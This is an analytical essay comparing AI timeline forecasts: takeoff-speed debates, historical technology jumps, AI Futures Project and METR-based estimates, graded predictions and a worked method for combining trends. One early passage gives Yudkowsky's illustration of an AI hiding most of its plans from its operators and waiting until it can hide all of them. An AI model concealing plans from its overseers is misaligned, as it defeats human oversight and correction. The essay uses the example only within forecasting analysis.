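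Christiano gave a similar answer about evolution. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but humans have flown to the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. Christiano said that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when it is not being optimised. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expected the usefulness of AI to grow more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point of the example, which is that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once.

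Yudkowsky's more general point, which is harder to answer, is that anyone looking back can find something that changed continuously. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. An AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators is only a little less capable than one that can hide all of them, but it has good reason not to act until it can hide the rest. So a forecaster who says that progress will be continuous has predicted very little until they name the quantity.

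Christiano named a specific quantity, AI's ability to make further AI progress without human help, and expected it to improve gradually. In a later comment, he guessed that people alone were doubling the efficiency of AI about once a year. Once AI did most of the work, the doubling time might be six months, and it would keep getting shorter. He added that if takeoff was fast, AI companies might still be only 1% of the economy when it began. The ability he named could therefore improve gradually and takeoff could still surprise most people outside the industry.

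Most of this dispute is about the link function. Christiano thought that an AI with nearly all of the technology would have a sizeable part of the impact, while Yudkowsky thought it might have almost none. One reader of the exchange compared the problem to the Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation that economists had fitted to past data. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps explained in the late 1960s why it would fail, and in the 1970s unemployment and inflation rose together. A link function that fits past data can also fail when its underlying causes change, and takeoff would change them a great deal.

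### Looking for jumps in the past

The research group AI Impacts examined 37 trends to find out how often technology jumps. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) counts another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

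AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so its results don't show how common jumps are in general, but they do show how much depends on the metric. The forum post *AI Impacts*, which collects the results, includes the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, brought 2,085 years of progress on that measure, partly because ships had been getting faster so slowly. But the cable failed within weeks, so a measure of how quickly merchants could usually get news would not have jumped until the cable of 1866. Similarly, nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but the first ones were so expensive that energy per dollar may not have jumped.

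The study also counts against relying too much on Christiano's rule about effort. The speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic made six sudden jumps, each equal to more than ten years of progress, although armed forces had strong reasons to improve it all along. Heavy investment uses up the easy gains within one technology, but a different technology can still bring a sudden gain. A trend in a heavily optimised quantity, such as pretraining loss, is therefore a reasonable default for forecasting AI, but it may not continue.

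### One group, one target and several quantities

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about so much that their exchange can't show how much any one choice matters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison by extrapolating several quantities to forecast a single target, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They wrote the post in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and calculated from that estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold.

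| Quantity or method | Forecast date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x, put into the full AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The *research taste* method rates AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments on a human scale and assumes that this skill keeps improving at the recent pace of AI progress. The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Neither includes further speed-up from automation.

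The *self-reported labour uplift* method assumes that the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff will keep growing exponentially until it is large enough for SAR. Lifland and colleagues think that staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, which makes the forecast too early, but that uplift may grow faster than exponentially, which would make it too late.

The *automation levels* method extrapolates Anthropic's figures for the share of its research tasks that AI does with various degrees of independence. It too leaves out how automation affects the pace of progress.

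The forecast based on *uplift per ECI point* depends heavily on whether the gain per point is constant or rising. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes researchers twice as productive today, SAR requires an uplift of 32x, and each extra ECI point raises uplift by 5%. SAR is then 57 points away. If the gain per point instead starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point each time, SAR is only 27 points away. Lifland and colleagues infer that the gain per point has recently been rising, and their method extends that rise in a straight line. The resulting date for SAR is December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since.

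The *filtered model* starts with thousands of simulated futures from the full AI Futures Model and keeps those in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median remaining future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. That is higher than the usual starting point in the simple taste method, and in the full model automation also speeds up later progress. For these two reasons, the filtered model's date is at least five months earlier.

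The filtered date deserves less weight than the others. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model assigned a probability below 4% to an acceleration of 1.7x by November. The filter therefore keeps only unusual futures, with parameters extreme enough to produce the observed figure. If the model was wrong about something else, those parameters will be wrong too. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated acceleration of 1.2x in May moves the forecast later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most of the futures that pass the first filter.

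All these dates fall within about 17 months of each other, much as the group's different methods for forecasting an Automated Coder (AC) had roughly agreed in August. Some of that agreement arises because the methods share an author team, a target and a good deal of data from one company. The team also says it published quickly and may have made errors. One of Lifland and colleagues' other checks, a simple model by Tom Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away, but only on the assumption that AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips.

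### Changing one assumption at a time

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts for us to compare the effect of changing the extrapolated quantity with the effects of other changes. Each row below shows forecasts by the same people before and after a change.

| What changed | Target | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: labour uplift instead of research taste | SAR | from July or September 2027 to mid-2028 |
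| Threshold: required 80% time horizon of one year instead of three | AC | about six months earlier |
| Link function: exponential instead of superexponential growth of the horizon | AC | from 2029 to 2034 |
| Feedback: less speed-up of research before full coding automation | AC | a significant part of a three- to five-year delay |
| Evidence: METR's study and other news | SAR | from about 2030 to 2027 |

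The threshold change comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lowering the threshold accounts for roughly a third of that move, and most of the rest probably comes from faster growth in the horizon. The feedback change dates from December 2025, when the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that projected a smaller research speedup from AI before it could do all the coding. The last row shows Lifland's median.

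For this group of forecasters, the choice of quantity and the choice of link function have been about equally important in proportion to the time left. In November 2026, changing the quantity moved the forecast from July 2027 to mid-2028, which lengthened the wait from eight months to about twenty, a factor of two and a half. In December 2025, changing the link function moved AC from 2029 to 2034, which lengthened the wait by about the same factor. The link function looks much more important in calendar time, at about five years against one, but the forecasters changed it when AC was still years away, and any uncertainty about growth has less effect on the date as the target gets closer.

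### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Christiano

Disagreements between people are much larger, at least when one compares their median dates. These are some of the main forecasts of 2026:

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | above 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | about one in three within a year |
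| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026). Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, said they differed mainly in how likely they thought a software-only singularity was, meaning runaway self-improvement without more chips. He gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and thought Kokotajlo's figure was above 50%. These figures nearly match their forecasts for AI beyond any human expert, so their disagreement comes almost entirely from their beliefs about feedback and very little from the choice of quantity.

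Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities of a software-only singularity, 20% and a little over 50%, is not huge. Their dates look much further apart. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Suppose that a software-only singularity would bring full automation before 2029, and that without one the date is equally likely to fall at any time in the following thirty years. A 20% chance of the singularity then gives a median of 2040, a 40% chance gives 2034, and a chance above 50% gives a date before 2029, so changing this probability alone can move the median by more than a decade.

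Christiano's forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's than it first appears. It comes from a separate interview published by Patel and concerns systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His one-in-three figure covers a single year and assumes that developers don't slow down. If the same chance applied to each year that followed, the probability before 2029 would be a little over 55%. Christiano, who argued for smooth progress in 2021, now expects superintelligence about as soon as Kokotajlo does. These positions are compatible because smooth progress can also be fast. Erdil names belief in a software-only singularity as his main difference with Christiano too.

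The feedback assumption matters so much because forecasts that start from the same value of the same quantity can differ widely depending on it. Cotra points out that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. To use round numbers, suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again after as much progress as people used to make in a year. The first doubling then takes six months, the next three months, the one after that six weeks, and the whole infinite series takes one year. If each doubling instead requires 50% more progress than the last, the series takes two years. If each requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes six months, so the doublings don't come any faster over time.

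Agreement among the most alarmed forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as part of a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Cotra also thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. They all rely heavily on the METR study, and Anthropic redacted most of its important evidence. Mother Jones reports that even within this community, most people expect the worst risks in a few years, not a few months.

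### A stricter target

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, half a year before METR's study. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Combining the two gives only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

Much of the gap between this panel and Lifland's group comes from the definition. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last such occupation. SAR concerns one occupation, so it could arrive decades earlier without either forecast being wrong. TED-AI is a fairer comparison because it also covers nearly all cognitive work, and there the gap is still about two decades. Some of that gap must come from what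 the forecasters knew, since Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years after the survey. The rest probably comes from disagreement about feedback, but the panel's published medians don't show how its members reasoned.

Mowshowitz complains that people often don't say whether they are timing the arrival of a system, its first large effect on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He considers SAR in 2027 slightly less likely than not. He and Lifland's group are forecasting the same thing from much the same evidence, and their forecasts differ only slightly.

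### From the best AI researcher to the best at everything

Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, so they think it could follow SAR within months. The economist Karthik Tadepalli considers this step the crux. His earlier check of METR's result had convinced him, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he has become less comfortable with what people infer from it. Those who expect a long wait between SAR and TED-AI often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. But they doubt that an automated researcher could quickly learn other professions, because it would need data that it can only get from outside AI research. METR studied research at one AI company, so its findings have no bearing on that doubt. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told Patel that AI's inefficient use of data would soon disappear once research sped up. Most of the disagreement between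 these two views is about the step from SAR to TED-AI.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from experimental compute. In the simple production function that gives labour and experiments equal weight, a 1.7x acceleration requires AI to make researchers 7.4 times as productive if experimental compute stays on its earlier trend, but only 3.7 times as productive if experimental compute has doubled relative to that trend. Progress would be equally fast in both cases, but more of it would depend on chips in the second, and AI research can't produce chips by itself.

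In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report strongly supports the conclusion that full automation of AI research is close. He finds only moderate support for a second conclusion that people often draw with it, that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed chips. He divides the feedback loop into three stages. A higher ECI yields more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again.

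METR's evidence made Davidson much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate rise in the index had brought a large increase in labour. On the second stage, he argues that a doubling of the pace shows that a lack of chips for experiments has not yet stopped the gains, though it still could. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs. He changed his view of the third stage only a little, because part of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier to find. He adds that sceptics who deny that AI labour caused the acceleration have to explain it some other way, and if ordinary research effort now yields more than it used to, the third stage is stronger than they thought.

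That argument is incomplete because a one-time gain could also be the explanation. If reinforcement learning or a larger training run sped up progress only once, the third stage was strong for a year but may not be strong next year.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson doubts that rapid gains in mathematics and coding will have large effects elsewhere soon. He asks whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or many particular skills, and argues that a country would not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice. He also argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and expected the AI revolution to be gradual,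 like the agricultural and industrial ones.

Hanson's point about skills deserves more weight than his evidence from the market. He writes that AI companies' revenue has levelled off, but Anthropic's was still growing quickly in October. Total pay may also fall when a worker's output becomes cheaper, unless customers buy enough extra software to make up for it. Hanson and Kokotajlo would still disagree if they used the same chart, because Hanson doubts that even an accelerating trend in coding and mathematics would soon transform the economy.

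### When the quantity does make the difference

The November comparison probably understates how much the choice of quantity matters, because Lifland and colleagues chose among measures of research inside one leading company. Naam wants forecasters to use records of real work instead of benchmarks. METR's trend, which doubles every four months, reaches a 50% horizon of one work-month in May 2027. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026 that doubles every five months, and so reaches one work-month in spring 2029. Using real tasks instead of benchmark tasks therefore makes the forecast two years later.

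Changing the required success rate moves the forecast date much further. In the same OpenAI data, the 80% horizon was only about 16 minutes and seemed to be doubling every year and a half to two years. At that rate it would not reach a work-month until the early 2040s. There is too little data to rely on that date, but the same records can support both an early and a late forecast. A forecaster who accepts a 50% success rate, because an agent can try again or a person can discard the failures, gets a date before the end of the decade, while one who needs an agent that seldom fails gets a date more than ten years later.

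In this case, the choice of quantity accounts for most of the disagreement, and more evidence could settle it. If OpenAI's 80% horizon began to double every few months, Naam's main argument would be much weaker. Hanson would want to see AI raise output in jobs other than coding, and Erdil would need evidence that progress keeps accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

People may also choose a quantity because it suits what they already believe. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that those who consider AI a normal technology "prefer to look at market indicators", while a critic of his had cited the rapid growth of METR's time horizon and the ECI. But market indicators don't always give late dates. Erdil's extrapolation of NVIDIA's revenue reached its threshold around 2033.

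## How have these forecasts fared, and how should they be combined?

The easiest of these forecasts to grade is *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, because its authors gave figures for several quantities at once. They later worked out how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 50% means half the predicted pace. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, but the individual results varied widely:

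| Quantity | Prediction and outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% predicted by mid-2025, 74.5% achieved |
| 80% time horizon | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the curve |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion predicted, about $20 billion achieved |
| Top valuation of an AI company | $500 billion predicted for June, reached by October |
| Uplift in AI software research | 17% of the predicted pace |
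| Compute | mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The time horizon has two grades because the group had shared a graph that contained an error. Progress was slightly ahead of the group's actual model but well behind the curve on the graph. The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to faulty checks in the test. The group's grade of about 80% for revenue is an average of revenue and valuation. Valuation scored 44%, so revenue alone must have scored about 116%.

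The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average over categories, which gives 58% to 66%, because it is less sure about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute companies will have.

### Why uplift scored 17%

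Uplift got a low grade mostly because the starting estimate was wrong. When the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published the trial in which developers took longer with AI than without it. The group now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for April.

Suppose a forecaster estimated uplift at 1.10x in April and predicted 1.22x by December, but the true values were 1.00x and 1.12x. Uplift grew by 0.12, exactly as predicted, but a grader who measured from the mistaken 1.10x would find growth of only 0.02, or 17% of the predicted rise.

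The two readings give very different dates. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If uplift is following the predicted line nine months late, the coder arrives in December 2027. If uplift is growing at 17% of the predicted pace, the coder takes 135 months and arrives in 2036. Kokotajlo says the first reading is right, because the slope was similar to what the group expected but the whole line was lower. But the group had no good measurements of uplift at either end of the year, so the evidence for the slope is weak too.

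### Grading a scenario that was faster than its authors' forecasts

A pace of 65% is slower than the scenario, but the scenario's timeline was not the group's median forecast at publication. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Reaching that milestone in mid-2028 would mean a pace of about 60%, and reaching it in mid-2030 would mean about 37%. On this measure, 2025 went roughly as Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected.

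By August 2026 the group's grade had risen to between 70% and 90%. It rose partly because the group dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which had gone badly, and those about late-2025 compute. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The worst miss in August was a prediction about how much the public would care about AI. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but most of his political and cultural forecasts failed. Extrapolating exponential trends is not much help in predicting what governments will do.

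AI's acceleration of AI research, the quantity with the worst grade, moved ahead of schedule in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9x by the end of 2026, and a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress already implies more than 2x for algorithms alone.

Other figures for 2026 are again mixed. The scenario put the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion and its valuation at $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's run rate passed $80 billion in October, but the company sought a valuation of only $1.4 trillion. At the scenario's pace, the 80% time horizon should reach about 120 hours (three work-weeks) by the end of the year. If Mythos Preview's horizon was four hours in April and the horizon doubles every four months, it will be about 18 hours by then, almost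 a year behind the scenario.

### Panels, surveys and biological anchors

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam knowledge) and QuaLITY (understanding of long texts).

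The panel did no better with time horizons. In the April and May 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. If Naam is right that Mythos Preview has a horizon of four hours, that model, which Anthropic announced in April, had already passed both forecasts. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, though eight hours is only one doubling above Naam's figure.

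Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found his own March 2025 forecasts too slow. Progress was unusually fast in this period, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress, so the comparison is weak evidence that company leaders forecast well in general.

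Forecasters overestimated some quantities and underestimated others. In a survey at the end of 2024, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model got 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Ajeya Cotra made both mistakes in her own answers.

The older compute-based forecasts failed on a single parameter, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A comment under the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on chip performance per dollar. But Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. From 2020 to 2026, that error compounds to make effective compute about 150 times too low. Her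 estimate relied mainly on progress in training networks to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and progress on easy tasks tends to be slower because researchers have already found most of the savings.

### A critic with six curves

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal criticized the model behind the scenario's date in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model assigned about 40% probability to superexponential growth in the time horizon, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Such a curve reaches infinity on the same date even if the starting horizon is a few nanoseconds, so today's horizon has little influence on the forecast.

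titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was now about two thirds faster than in 2022 thanks to AI, while one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3% to 30%. And two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, although one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

To show how loosely the data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six defensible curves, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The two fastest, which reached at least one forecaster's threshold by mid-2026, have since proved wrong. The others have not fared equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Naam's figure for Mythos Preview, thirteen months later, is four hours. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would have given just under an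 hour, while the 3.5-month doubling time of 2024–2025 would have given about 3.6 hours. The recent pace was therefore a much better guide than the long-run average that titotal thought forecasters should estimate.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph the group had shared did not represent the model's typical runs, and dropped one argument for superexponential growth. He defended using judgement where data were missing, arguing that leaving out an important factor is also a guess, and called the model the "least bad" available. The choice of curve was largely arbitrary, as titotal said, but Lifland was right that a plain fit to past data would not have been safer.

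The AI Futures Project's forecasts did not become steadily more accurate as it revised them. Its December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed a smaller early speed-up from AI, but by METR's estimate the speed-up was large within a year.

### A result that the model called unlikely

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance to a 1.7x acceleration. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied an acceleration of that size. Suppose someone had thought the model was 80% likely to be roughly right, and that a 1.7x acceleration had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. Learning that the acceleration was real would cut their confidence in the model to about 35%.

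But 1.7x is an estimate, and METR's plausible range for the total acceleration allows AI's contribution to be as low as 1.2x, which would not have surprised anyone much. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on Anthropic's AECI chart. The answer depends on the redacted evidence, and a sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complains that the report "is missing too much."

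### Three anchors and one answer

The August model was also the AI Futures Project's first attempt to combine several quantities formally. The group had previously used only the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AC would require, but it now makes separate estimates from revenue and coding uplift as well. For the time horizon and revenue, a forecaster guesses the value at which AC will arrive, and the model calculates the effective compute that corresponds to it. For uplift, the model calculates the required effective compute from today's uplift and its doubling time.

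The model then converts each requirement into a range of dates, using the same forecast of effective compute. Finally it mixes the three ranges:

P(AC by date t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t),

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities from the three methods and the weights add up to 1. If the methods give 60%, 50% and 40% for some date and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture gives 53%. Each forecaster chose their own weights, and the group gave uplift the most.

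Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer "independently", which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates, which helps keep the estimates independent. The data also come from different sources (METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts).

The three methods also have much else in common. If they all put AC 30 ECI points above today's level, they all forecast it in two years at 15 points a year and in three years at 10, so they agree equally well when the shared pace is wrong. Brendan Halstead called the input series "somewhat rough" and noted that nobody had updated them since December. The same person also guessed the horizon and revenue at AC, and would naturally choose values that fit one mental picture of such a system. Kokotajlo cited the pace of *AI 2027* as a fourth method that agreed, but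 the grade for that pace is partly an average of the same quantities.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between the errors. If three estimates each have a standard error of 12 months, the standard error of their average is

12 × √((1 + 2ρ)/3) months.

With independent errors (ρ = 0), this is 6.9 months. With ρ at 0.8, it is 11.2 months, barely better than a single estimate. Nobody has measured ρ for the three anchors, but the November revision gives some indication of it. When METR's estimate changed the group's view of the pace of progress, the group revised its forecasts despite the August agreement. Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and now expects one in 2027.

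### A procedure, with one worked run

These failures suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to combine several trends:

1. Fix the target, including whether the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.
2. Choose quantities from different links of the chain from money to output.
3. Write down each threshold before calculating any dates.
4. Extend each quantity with a range for its growth and, where possible, its threshold and present value.
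5. List the assumptions that the forecasts share, and change each one to see whether all the dates move together.
6. State in advance which readings would change the forecast.

This trial run uses AC as the target and assumes no deliberate slowdown. The time horizon, coding uplift and revenue come from different links. Kokotajlo has published thresholds for the first two, an 80% time horizon of one work-year and an uplift of 20x. The revenue threshold had to be invented for this run and is $1 trillion a year, with a range from $300 billion to $3 trillion.

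| Quantity | Latest value | Doubling time | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | 4 hours, April 2026 | 4 months (2.9 to 6.4) | April 2029 | June 2028 to early 2031 |
| Coding uplift minus one | 1, August 2026 | 5 months (3.5 to 7) | May 2028 | May 2027 to June 2030 |
| Anthropic's run rate | $81 billion, October 2026 | 5.4 months (3.6 to 7.6) | June 2028 | May 2027 to February 2030 |

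The uplift range also allows for present uplift anywhere from 1.2x to 4x, but the time-horizon range is too narrow because it assumes a fixed threshold.

The rows can be combined by assuming that each range has an 80% chance of containing the true date, with half the total probability on each side of the central date and an even spread within each side of the range. The chance of AC by the end of 2028 is then about 36% from the time horizon, 62% from uplift and 63% from revenue. The combined chance is 56% if uplift gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, and 54% if all three are weighted equally, so the choice between these weightings makes little difference.

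All three rows depend on a more important assumption, that recent growth, which already includes whatever help AI now gives, will continue. If everything runs 50% faster from December 2026, the central date for the time horizon moves to mid-2028 and the other two to around the end of 2027. The three rows would still agree about as well as before.

For the last step, the time horizon offers a fairly easy test. At four months per doubling, the 80% horizon should be 32 hours in April 2027. A reading of 16 hours would imply a doubling time of six months and move that row to late 2030, while 64 hours would imply three months and move it to mid-2028. Uplift could move the forecast further if someone measured it well. A reliable figure of 1.2x for August 2026 would put AC in May 2029 at the same doubling time, and 8x would put it in March 2027.
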